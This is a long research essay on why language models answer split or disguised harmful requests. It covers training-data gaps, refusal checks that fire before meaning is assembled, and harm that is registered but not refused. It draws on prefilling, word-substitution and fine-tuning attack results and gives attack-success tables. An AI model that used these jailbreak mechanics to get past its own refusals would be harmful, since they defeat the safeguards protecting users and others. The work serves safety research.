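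Liu and colleagues next measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Most of the harmful instructions had a higher perplexity in the completion than in the query, and they took this as a sign that few such instructions had appeared in completions during training. A simpler explanation is that assistants seldom begin their replies with a user's question, harmful or not. "How do I grow a strawberry" would probably also have a higher perplexity in the completion, but Liu and colleagues did not test any harmless instructions.

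The third test checks the inequalities most directly. For a fixed reply $d$ of $m$ tokens, log-perplexity is $-\frac{1}{m}\log \pi(d \mid x)$, so a reply with lower perplexity is more probable. When the bare harmful instruction was moved into the completion, a standard refusal became less probable in every case, as predicted, but a cooperative reply became more probable in only about half of the cases. The cooperative reply became more probable more often when agreeable words such as "Sure" came before the instruction.

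Finally, Liu and colleagues measured how placement affects the attack's success, using five open models and their 120 harmful questions. They wrote the opening of the harmful answer they expected from the attack, in which the model agrees to help, restates the request and begins the first step. They then added this opening either to the completion or to the end of the query. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in each condition.

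| Model | Safety fine-tuning | Plain question | Attack alone | Attack, opening in completion | Attack, opening in query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Supervised, human feedback | 0 | 69.2 | 75.8 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised | 11.7 | 94.1 | 97.5 | 56.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Supervised, preference | 2.5 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 64.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Supervised, preference | 5.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 | 71.6 |
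| Vicuna-13B | Supervised | 15.8 | 100 | 100 | 90.8 |

For Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 75.8% of the questions when the opening was in the completion and on 9.2% when the same words were in the query. The gap appeared in all five models, regardless of how they were fine-tuned. It was smallest for Vicuna, which has little safety training to get around.

However, most of the gap comes from the last column. Adding the opening to the completion raised success by at most 6.6 percentage points over the attack alone, probably because the models were already writing something similar. Adding it to the query cut Llama 2's rate from 69.2% to 9.2%, but the opening contains the harmful request in plain words, so putting it there removes the disguise. The drop is good evidence that Llama 2 refuses harmful text in queries, which nobody disputed, but weaker evidence that it has no defence against such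 text in completions.

The opening restates the request and also agrees to it. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the agreement matters a great deal. They kept the instruction to restore the request in the completion but removed the wording that pushed the model to comply. Success fell from 69.2% to 5.8% on Llama 2, from 94.1% to 17.5% on Mistral and from 90.8% to 28.3% on Mixtral, and they attribute the falls to direct refusals. Only Zephyr stayed high, at 85.0%. If a request escaped refusal just by appearing in the completion, the other models should have kept answering, unless they refused before restoring it. The success rates don't reveal whether they did. The bias that Liu and colleagues describe may not be enough without pressure to comply, which belongs to a different explanation, competing objectives.

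### Inferring coverage from behaviour

To test this explanation, someone has to find out what the training covered without looking at whether the attack worked. Otherwise the argument is circular, because we would be inferring the training's coverage from the attack's result and then using that coverage to explain the result.

Outsiders can't check this explanation against the training data of closed models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses about GPT-4 and Claude only indirectly, and Liu and colleagues say the same of their own verification. Open weights don't help much, because nobody can read the training examples from them. A model with published training data would be a better subject, because researchers could count how often a harmful request appears inside a completion, record what follows it, and check whether models with more such examples refuse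 more often. None of the work discussed here includes such a count.

The explanation must also account for why refusal stops where it does. Refusal clearly generalizes to some extent, so the absence of split requests from the training data is not a sufficient explanation. A model that has learned to refuse pineapple questions will refuse ones that were not in its training data, in wordings nobody anticipated. Developers have claimed that safety training carries over between languages, though Wei and colleagues take the success of Base64 attacks as a reason for caution about how far it carries over. In the Tülu 3 models that Zhang and colleagues studied, further training improved the harm gap on encoded requests about as much as on plain ones, but did not eliminate the difference between the two.

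Safety training may teach a model to react to particular words rather than to the subject of a request. If every forbidden question in the data contains the word "pineapple", a model that reacts to the word does as well in training as one that recognises the subject, so training does not favour recognising the subject. The rest of the model's training may also make it more likely to comply. Messages that define variables and ask for strings to be joined are nearly always harmless, so the model has learned to follow them. Both explanations are plausible, but they remain guesses until someone tests them on split requests.

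Combining techniques may also take a request further from the training data than any of them does alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesizes that attacks a model resists individually can therefore succeed together. This fits an earlier result in *Jailbroken*, where the strongest combination worked on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4, far more than the simple attacks in it did separately. An attack that splits a request, has the model restore it and demands an agreeable answer also combines techniques in this way.

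Even a good account of the training data would not explain what happens inside the model. A model without suitable examples might fail to recognise the assembled question as forbidden, or it might recognise it but not have learned to refuse at that point.

### Training on harmful text inside completions

If a shortage of examples causes the weakness, adding examples should reduce it. Liu and colleagues recommend including varied forms of harmful instructions in both the queries and the completions of the training data. They did not test this, but other researchers have trained models on similar data.

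*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a typical recipe with three kinds of training example. The first pairs a harmless query with a helpful answer, the second pairs a harmful query with a refusal, and the third pairs a harmful query with the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. For the pineapple model, a completion of the third kind would start to explain how to twist off the leafy crown, then stop and decline to discuss pineapples.

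Researchers usually test such training with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Qi and colleagues report that training on recoveries of this kind often made models meaningfully more robust to common attacks. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that models trained on continuations of harmful openings refused prefilled answers much more reliably, while models without that training tended to become more vulnerable as the opening got longer. Direct preference optimization was also less effective against prefilling than supervised fine-tuning on safe replies.

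Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested how far the benefit extends. They collected long harmful answers from a model they had deliberately misaligned, started another model's response with the first part of each answer, and checked whether it refused within the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, an ordinary Gemma-2-9B model refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests. A version trained to refuse in the middle of a response did so between 47% and 61% of the time. This large difference is the best support for the coverage explanation, because the two versions differed mainly in whether they had been trained to refuse mid-response.

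However, the trained models refused less often as the harmful text grew longer. Fifty steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. The training also made models refuse more harmless requests, often at double-digit rates.

A user who splits a request into pieces such as "pine" and "apple" controls only the prompt, whereas a prefilling attacker writes the start of the model's response. The most relevant result for split requests may therefore be that special training did not protect Gemma from an automated attack that rewords the prompt. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this attack, it succeeded on 47 of 50 requests with the specially trained model and 46 with the ordinary one. The same kind of training did make Llama 2 more robust to attacks through the prompt, but Llama 2 also refused more harmless requests.

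None of these studies reports training a model on queries that contain only fragments, paired with completions that restore the forbidden question and then refuse it. Such training would also need harmless examples in the same form, with the strawberry question restored and answered, or the model might learn to refuse anything in pieces. Researchers could then train the model on requests disguised with named variables and test it on requests disguised with hidden letters. If it refused harmful requests only in the form it was trained on, developers would have to anticipate every new disguise.

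Work from 2026 gives mixed indications of how far such training would generalise. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a Llama 3 model to stop once a harmful passage had begun, even mid-sentence, and found that this did not guarantee the same behaviour on other harmful content. *INSEP* (2026), a defence against removal of a model's refusal direction, uses more varied training. It pairs each harmful prompt with an opening drawn at random from a pool of 86 and tests with separate openings, so that a model cannot pass by memorising particular phrases.

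Refusal can also extend to answers already in progress, even with little direct training on them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method aimed at attacks through the prompt, and tests it on answers prefilled with 5 to 25 agreeable tokens. Across five models, average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It never exceeded 5.5% in three of the models, so the other two must still have averaged about 46% or more. The paper concludes that some models may need explicit training on prefilled answers. But the three models with low attack success learned to refuse at a position the method had not specifically targeted, so a gap in the training data doesn't by itself determine where a model will fail to refuse.

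## Second explanation: the check comes before the meaning is complete

A model might work out that "pine" and "apple" make a forbidden question, but only after it would normally have refused. This explanation assumes that the model can recognise and refuse the question if the meaning is assembled in time. The delay could arise in two ways. Within the processing of a single token, refusal may depend on the early or middle layers, while the assembled meaning forms in later ones. Over the whole reply, the model may decide whether to refuse in its first few words, and a joining task fills those words with something harmless.

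### A check that runs too early

Software has a well-known fault of this kind, the time-of-check to time-of-use bug. Suppose a program should open a file only if the user has permission to read it. The program uses the file's name to check the permission, then uses the name again a moment later to open the file. An attacker who swaps the file between the two steps gets the program to open one it never checked. Each step works correctly, but the program is safe only if the name still refers to the same file.

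Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, suggested that something similar happens between the layers of a language model. Imagine that refusal depends on what layer 12 holds about the request, while the answer depends on layer 25. If layer 12 still holds a tree and a fruit, nothing there calls for a refusal. By layer 25 the model has put the two together, and it answers a question about pineapples. (The comparison is loose in one respect, because nobody swaps anything while the model is running. The model's own processing produces the change.)

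Attention makes the delay hard to recover from. At any layer, a token receives information only from that same layer's activations at earlier tokens. Let $m$ be the first layer at which the activation at "apple" holds the combined meaning, and let $c$ be the last layer at which a forbidden meaning can still set off a refusal. Later tokens cannot get the combined meaning from "apple" before layer $m$, however many of them follow. They could join the fragments themselves, but that would probably take them about as many layers. The model then refuses the plain question and answers the split one if

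$$m_{\text{plain}} \le c < m_{\text{split}}.$$

In the plain question $m$ is small, since the word "pineapple" brings most of its meaning with it at the first layer.

### Reading a word's meaning layer by layer

Yona and colleagues studied word substitution rather than split requests. In this related attack, the context leads a model to interpret a harmless word as a forbidden one. In the pineapple example, the model would receive a question about growing a "lantern" and explain how to grow a pineapple. The question has no pieces to join, but as with a split request, the forbidden word does not appear in it and its meaning has to form inside the model.

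To follow that meaning, they used Patchscopes, a method that gets a model to put its own activations into words. They took the activation at the substituted word after a given layer and inserted it into a second run of the model, replacing a placeholder in a short text that repeats each word it contains. The word the model then produces indicates what the activation stood for. They did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, recorded the probabilities of the harmless and the forbidden word, and averaged them over 29 requests.

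The harmless word dominated in the early layers and the forbidden word in the later ones. Yona and colleagues then found that Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction works best in this model at layer 12, where the harmless reading still dominated.

The layer version predicts this order of events, though Yona and colleagues offer it only as a suspicion. The 29 requests were all cases where refusal had failed. In other tests the same attack was sometimes refused, and it would help to know when the forbidden meaning appeared in those cases. If it also appeared after layer 12, its late appearance could not explain why refusal failed.

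It is also unclear how much layer 12 has to do with a check. The direction from that layer gives the best control over refusal, which makes the layer a good place to intervene. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing that direction at every layer, so their results don't show that what the later layers add has no effect on refusal.

Yona and colleagues report that Patchscopes output mostly reflects the current word in early layers and increasingly the next word in later ones. The harmless word would therefore fade in later layers whatever it had come to mean, so its fading is less informative than the rise of the forbidden word. They compared the probabilities with a baseline in which they inserted no activation, and the pattern held. They don't report the same measurement for a harmless substitution, which would show how much of the curve comes from Patchscopes itself.

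A simpler tool, the logit lens, converts an intermediate activation into a next-word prediction, as if it had come from the last layer. On one request to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it showed the forbidden word at the position of its substitute from about layer 55 onward. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it did not detect the substitution, although the attack works on models of that size. The layer at which a meaning seems to appear evidently depends a good deal on the method used to detect it.

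### A mixture of meanings instead of a delay

Yona and colleagues offer a competing explanation for their results. The activation may hold both meanings at once, with enough of the forbidden one to guide the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. They point to the largest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, where a weak hint at the hidden meaning was enough to get harmful answers. Stronger hints led to more refusals, which suggests that refusal depends on the forbidden meaning passing a threshold.

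However, the layer version can also account for this pattern, because a stronger hint might make the forbidden meaning form at an earlier layer, in time for the check. One could separate the two explanations by strengthening the hint step by step and recording the layer at which the meaning appears and how strong it becomes. It would favour timing if refusals began when the meaning moved below layer 12, and a mixture if they began as the meaning grew stronger at the same layer. Yona and colleagues don't report such a test.

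For split requests, it seems at least as plausible that the activations mix the meanings of the parts with the meaning of the whole. The model reads "pine" and "apple" as separate words before it joins them, and their separate meanings could remain in the activations afterwards. Reading refusal from a later layer would then help less than the timing account suggests, because the refusal signal might be diluted there too.

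### How harmfulness grows across layers

For ordinary harmful prompts there are measurements at every layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, computed a separate harm direction for each layer $l$,

$$v_l \propto \big(S_W^{(l)}\big)^{-1}\big(\mu_l^{\text{harm}} - \mu_l^{\text{safe}}\big),$$

and then took the cosine $p_l$ between $v_l$ and the activation at the last token of the prompt. The bracket on the right is the difference between averages that Arditi and colleagues used. The matrix $S_W^{(l)}$ measures how much prompts with the same label differ among themselves, and its inverse gives less weight to differences that come from length or wording.

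In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $p_l$ stayed near zero for harmful prompts up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at roughly 0.4 or higher. For benign prompts it stayed flat or wavered. Mohammad and Bayazıt report the same pattern in three other model families. (They also state a proposition that the curve must rise, but its assumptions include the rise, so the evidence is in the measurements.)

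If refusal in this model also depends on a layer near 12, it relies on a signal that is still growing at that point, even when the request is plain. If the model first needs a few layers to join fragments, the signal could still be too weak there to trigger refusal.

Other results in the study fit the layer version less well. Mohammad and Bayazıt defined an onset layer, the first at which $p_l$ exceeds a fixed threshold. The onset came at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and about layer 19 for prompts involving social stereotypes. If jailbreaks generally worked by delaying the harmful meaning, we would expect their onset to be late. These jailbreaks may not be a fair test, because the study does not report split requests separately, and the harm direction may be responding partly to the style of a jailbreak template. A model with a single check around layer 12 should also hardly ever refuse the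 stereotype prompts, but the study can't test this because it used the labels that came with the prompts and did not record refusals.

A rising curve can also make the early layers look less informative than they are. When Mohammad and Bayazıt restricted their classifier for Llama to layers 1 to 10, it scored 80.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. With only layers 22 and up, it scored 84.9, so most of what it needed for these prompts was already available in the early layers.

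### Refusal signals before the first word

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, also found usable information early. They trained a probe at each layer to separate prompts a model should refuse from ones it should answer, using only the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. To keep the probes from relying on style, they had another language model rewrite harmful prompts in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. They also kept similar prompts together when dividing about 10,000 prompts into training and test sets.

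The best linear probe in the first half of each model's layers classified 99.2% to 99.5% of the test prompts correctly. In Qwen-3.6-27B, that probe was at layer 32 of 64. The information needed for a refusal is therefore present about halfway through the layers, before the reply begins, at least when the request is stated plainly.

This makes an early check possible but doesn't show that the model has one. Collu and colleagues found similar accuracy across most layers, so their probes don't show which layer determines whether the model refuses. The labels came from the prompts' source datasets, so the model might have answered some of the prompts marked for refusal. Collu and colleagues also point out that a probe can detect information the model never uses. Mohammad and Bayazıt use their signal to filter harmful prompts, and Collu and colleagues use theirs to guide an automated search for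 jailbreaks. Neither study tracks a request from separate fragments to its assembled form.

Copying activations from one run to another gives stronger evidence about where refusal arises, because it changes what the model does. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, like the pineapple and strawberry questions. They ran the harmful prompt, copied its activations at one position and three neighbouring layers into the harmless prompt's run, and checked whether the model now refused the harmless prompt.

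Copying from the forbidden word had a strong effect even at shallow layers, as expected, since the word is already there. At the token right after the word, copying had almost no effect at shallow layers and the strongest effect in the middle ones. Hu and colleagues concluded that this is where the model puts the refusal together. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, copying from the token after the forbidden word caused refusals in over 60% of pairs at its best, compared with about 30% for the last token.

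This fits the idea that the middle layers matter. Splitting might disrupt refusal because a split question has no forbidden word from which refusal can start at shallow layers. Refusal can start at the last fragment at the earliest, and that fragment's activation has to take on the combined meaning before a refusal can form from it at the next token. Hu and colleagues mention a related limit of their detector, that an encoded request may not trigger the usual pattern if the model fails to decode it. A split request that gets a correct answer is different, since the model did work out what it meant.

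Their results are also evidence against a single fixed check. As the tokens got further from the forbidden word, the layers where copying worked best moved deeper. Refusal can still take effect in those deeper layers, but the model may only be continuing a refusal it began earlier. The experiments show which activations are enough to cause a refusal, but they don't show whether a meaning that first forms at layer 20 could start one.

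### Feeding the late meaning back in

Research on two-step questions offers a way to test the layer version directly. To name the mother of a song's singer, a model must first identify the singer and then recall the mother. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models identify the singer in lower layers and use the result in upper ones. A model that answers wrong may have identified the singer only after the layers that hold the fact about the mother.

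The study tested this by "back-patching", which feeds an activation from a later layer into an earlier one so that the model processes it again. The model then often produced the right answer, so it had the necessary knowledge but had computed the intermediate result too late to use it.

The same procedure should work for testing refusal. Researchers could take the activation at "apple" from a late layer, once it represents a pineapple, and feed it back into an early layer. If the model then refused, but still answered when they did the same with "straw" and "berry", that would be good evidence that the forbidden meaning normally forms too late to trigger refusal. If the model answered in both cases, timing between layers would be an unlikely cause. None of the studies discussed here reports this experiment.

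*Hopping Too Late* also suggests a limit on how late the model can assemble the meaning. To give correct advice without writing the question out, the model must identify the pineapple early enough to leave some layers for recalling how pineapples grow. The layer version of the explanation therefore works only if the meaning forms after the check but early enough to leave layers for finding the answer. Such a gap may well exist, but nobody has measured it for split requests.

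### When the model writes the question out

The layer version cannot explain what happens after a spoken reconstruction. Once the model has written "how do I grow a pineapple", those tokens enter at the first layer, just as a user's would. The forbidden word is then available from the first layer onward for every later token, so $m$ is small again and a check at layer 12 would have enough information. If the model still gives the advice, something other than a delay between layers must be responsible.

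A similar problem soon comes up in silent reconstruction. The model doesn't restate the question, but its advice will mention the leafy crown and probably use the word "pineapple". Once written, those words also enter at the first layer. A delay between layers could therefore explain why the model begins a silent answer, and perhaps why it writes the first sentence, but not why it finishes the answer.

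### Refusal in the first few words

The second version of the timing account could fill this gap. Qi and colleagues call a model's safety training "shallow" if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply. They show with a small calculation why that can look sufficient. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, with $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. In the extreme case,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0.$$

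Such a model never starts the harmful answer, so it passes any test in which it is only asked the question. But if something else produces the first token of that answer, the model is certain to continue it.

Real models are less extreme, though some come fairly close. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, almost as low as the safety-trained model's.

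They also tested the opposite case by starting the safety-trained model's replies with the beginning of a harmful answer. Five tokens were enough to produce harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests, and forty tokens raised the rate only to 57.0%, so most of the loss of safety happened within the first five. But even after forty tokens, 43% of the replies did not count as harmful, so the safety training still had some effect beyond the opening.

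Another experiment comes closer to showing that the protection depends mostly on the first tokens. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning but kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the originals, while constraining later tokens only loosely. This time the rate rose to only 4.6%.

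These results are from 2024 and concern older models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer in three models. Presenting the training examples in a different order roughly tripled the total suppression compared with standard direct preference optimization. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The training method therefore affects how far into an answer safety training reaches, though even the standard method had some effect in that range.

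### What the opening words can explain

Suppose the pineapple model begins its reply to a split request with "Joined together, the pieces read: how do I grow a pineapple?" The forbidden word appears about ten tokens in. The opening is harmless and doesn't resemble the start of any reply in which the model learned to refuse. If refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens, the model is already past the point where it usually refuses by the time it has written out the question.

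Unlike the layer version, the output version would explain why a model continues after writing out the reconstructed request, but it doesn't explain why the model began joining the fragments instead of refusing outright. By the time the model chooses its first word, it has processed every fragment and the markers that open the reply. If the combined meaning had formed by then, at a layer where it could affect refusal, the model could have refused immediately. The output version is therefore incomplete without the layer version, a mixture of meanings, or the simpler possibility that the model doesn't join the fragments until it starts writing. In 2023, Pirate Wires guessed that this last possibility was true of GPT-4.

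The output version also has trouble explaining Liu and colleagues' finding that their attack rarely worked on Llama 2 without the wording that pushed the model to comply. If an innocent opening were enough to get past refusal, the attack should have kept working without that wording, unless the model refused before restoring the question. Anyone with the saved replies could settle this by checking where each refusal begins. Refusals that come after the restored question would show that the model can still refuse at that point.

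This explanation also overlaps somewhat with the first, since Qi and colleagues trace shallow safety training to gaps in the training data. The output version describes where refusal is strong, and those gaps would explain why it is weak elsewhere. One could still test the effect of position separately by asking the pineapple question plainly and having the reply open with an unrelated harmless task. If the model gave the advice, a harmless opening would be enough and splitting would add little, but if it refused, the fragments themselves would matter.

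Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from replies that began with a harmful answer, whereas a reply to a joining task begins with harmless text and then states a harmful question. A model might stop more easily after a question than in the middle of instructions. However, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that it is hard to tell from the latest token whether an unfinished answer is harmful.

### Models that reason before they answer

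The output version is harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning first. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced how likely words such as "Okay" and "Sorry" were at each layer as a reasoning model began responding to harmful requests. In the deep layers, the agreeable words rose toward the top of the ranking whether or not the final answer was harmful. In such a model, an agreeable first word mostly means the reasoning has started.

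The reasoning itself can then change the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) split reasoning traces into sentences, had the model continue ten times from each sentence break, and scored the resulting answers. This shows where in the reasoning refusal or compliance becomes likely. The first token did not determine the outcome for the prompts tested, but the study used only prompts for which different reasoning led to different outcomes, so it doesn't show how common such prompts are.

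A reasoning model might therefore handle a split request differently. It could join "pine" and "apple" in its reasoning, so that the restored question would be processed from the first layer before the answer begins. Under both versions of the timing account, we should then expect more refusals. If such a model still explained how to grow the pineapple, timing would be a poor explanation for its failure to refuse.

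*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) gives reason to doubt that this extra chance always helps. The study used a probe to estimate how strongly models' activations pointed toward refusal throughout their reasoning about harmful requests. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the activations pointed toward refusal during the reasoning, but the score dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

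## Third explanation: the model registers the harm but does not refuse

A model might join "pine" and "apple" early enough to refuse, register that the question is forbidden, and answer it anyway. "Register" means only that the activations carry a signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. This explanation requires that signal to be separate from whatever produces a refusal, and something in the message to prevent the signal from leading to one. There is fairly good evidence that the two are separate for plain requests and for some jailbreaks, but it does not come from split requests.

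### Two signals at two positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal, which Arditi and colleagues could not do, by including harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. The model had often refused the harmless requests because of an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room. The study covered three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

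Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the marker tokens that follow it. Attention lets both positions draw on the whole request, but the models refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out these markers. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 to 17 percentage points. The models seem to form much of the refusal while they process the markers.

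To see what each position holds, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored every other request by which average its activation $h$ was closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

At the last token of the request, the activations grouped requests by content. Harmful requests that the model had answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless ones that it had refused mostly scored below. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped requests by whether the model went on to answer or refuse. If the model answered a pineapple question, the activations would therefore resemble those for a forbidden request at the question's last word and those for an acceptable request a few tokens later.

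The separation also appears outside these three models. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several passes instead of writing it word by word. A classifier trained on the activations of their replies gave harmful answers a median score of 0.998 and refusals of harmless requests a median of 0.008. If the classifier had been detecting refusal, those scores should have been the other way round. (A tenth of the harmless refusals still scored above 0.91, so it probably picked up some refusal as well.)

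### Steering the two signals apart

Grouping doesn't show that either signal has any effect, so Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for each from the difference between two averages, as Arditi and colleagues had. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request, and the refusal direction is the difference between the averages for refused and answered requests at the last marker.

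Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. We would expect this if harmfulness normally leads to refusal, but it doesn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore designed a task in which the directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

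When a model is asked whether a request about growing strawberries is harmful, the correct answer is "No". Adding a direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly". Adding a direction that only makes the model more inclined to decline should leave the answer at "No", since a refusal might also begin that way. In the experiment, the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not change the model's judgment.

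This is the best evidence that the signals are separate, because it comes from changing the activations and not just reading them. A later paper, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), uses the same task to sort attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, into those that recognise harm and those that carry out a refusal.

The task is less informative about how strongly harmfulness drives refusal when nobody asks the model about harm. The link looks strong in Llama 3. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, however, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction, so a model may register harm clearly and still have only a weak tendency to refuse because of it.

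### What jailbreaks did to each signal

Zhao and colleagues measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak: near-gibberish strings added after the request, persuasive rewording, and templates written around an intact request. The strings and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero too, so the activations resembled those for harmless requests.

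They also used the sign of the harmfulness score as a detector. The table gives its accuracy on successful jailbreaks, which is the percentage that still scored as harmful.

| Model | Gibberish string | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

The third explanation fits the two Llama models very well on template jailbreaks, but it fits Qwen2 only about half the time. On persuasion jailbreaks, it fits none of the three models consistently. A jailbreak can evidently work whether or not the model registers the harm, so success alone doesn't show which happened.

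Split requests are hard to place in this table. They come with a template, but the templates Zhao and colleagues tested left the request in plain view, so the model did not have to reassemble it. In an exploratory comparison, Kwon applied a harm probe to a range of disguises. The harm signal remained under role play and changes of tense but disappeared under encodings the model could not decode. A split request that gets a correct answer falls between these two cases, because the model decoded it but the prompt never contained the forbidden word.

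Fine-tuning results also suggest that the signals are separate. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. Training can therefore change whether a model refuses without much changing what it registers as harmful. The third explanation would then be compatible with the first, because a gap in safety training might leave the pineapple question registered as forbidden but not connected to a refusal.

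### Competing objectives

The best-known explanation for why a model can register the harm and still not refuse is competing objectives, which *Jailbroken* proposed alongside mismatched generalization. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that makes the model choose between doing something that safety training discourages and giving a reply that the rest of its training strongly discourages.

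The template of a split request can create such a conflict. Joining some strings is harmless, and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions, so the model starts on the puzzle. Once it has written "Joined together, the pieces read", text prediction favours finishing the sentence. Once it has stated a question that it was told to answer, text prediction and instruction following both favour answering, while safety training favours stopping.

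Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 with requests in plain words. One attack told the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase that, in ordinary text, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow. When they changed the phrase to "Hello!", the attack stopped working. Another attack gave the model rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When they reversed the rules to encourage the model to apologise, it gave no harmful answers to any prompt in the set. The requests were the same in both versions of each attack, so the difference came from the instructions' pressure not to refuse.

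The closest evidence for disguised requests comes from Liu and colleagues, whose attack mostly failed on three of four models once they removed the wording that pushed the model to comply. Competing objectives explains this result better than the other two accounts do, because the request was still just as well hidden and took the model just as much work to restore.

This explanation risks explaining too much, because we can describe any successful jailbreak as helpfulness outweighing safety. We can test it only if we can identify the pressure in advance and vary it without changing the request. It also doesn't explain how the pressure acts inside the model. The pressure might weaken the refusal signal, or the signal might remain and lose to a stronger tendency to continue. A puzzle could weaken the signal just by taking a long time to solve, because Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in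 *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken it.

### Replies with the opening supplied

The clearest cases of a model answering a request it has registered as harmful come from prefilling attacks. Kwon gave 100 harmful requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that starting its reply with a short agreeable phrase reduced refusals from 100 to 3. A harm probe gave the answered requests an average score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Larger models refused somewhat more often under attack, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still refusing 24% of the requests and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refusing 15%.

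Kwon measured the probe score at the last token of the prompt, so words supplied after that point cannot change it. Kwon acknowledges that this keeps the signal intact by construction. The high score shows that the model had registered the harm before the reply began, but not that the signal lasted into the reply.

Kwon also ran a small exploratory test on 24 requests whose harmfulness depends on the user's intent, such as how to get into a locked phone. Each request appeared with an innocent context (the user's own phone), with a harmful one (an ex-partner's phone), and with no context. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 33% of the innocent versions, 71% of the harmful ones and 62% of those without context. Kwon used the difference between the model's average activations on the innocent and harmful versions as a direction for intent.

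Without context, the model refused 15 of the 24 requests, and its activations for those 15 lay, on average, toward the harmful end of the intent direction. When Kwon supplied an agreeable opening, the model answered all 15.

The test suggests that the effect is not limited to requests with obviously harmful wording, but it is too small to show much more. A model that refused 18% of such requests after a supplied opening would answer 15 in a row about one time in twenty. The test also used only one small model. Kwon chose the layer where intent was easiest to read, and even there the reading had an AUC of 0.76. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Kwon scored the replies by searching for refusal phrases. As in the main test, the supplied opening could not have changed the reading of intent.

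In another experiment, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. In the version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without safety training, which had no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, the same change cut the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%. Kwon concluded that a supplied opening works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, which is the part of competing objectives that comes from pretraining.

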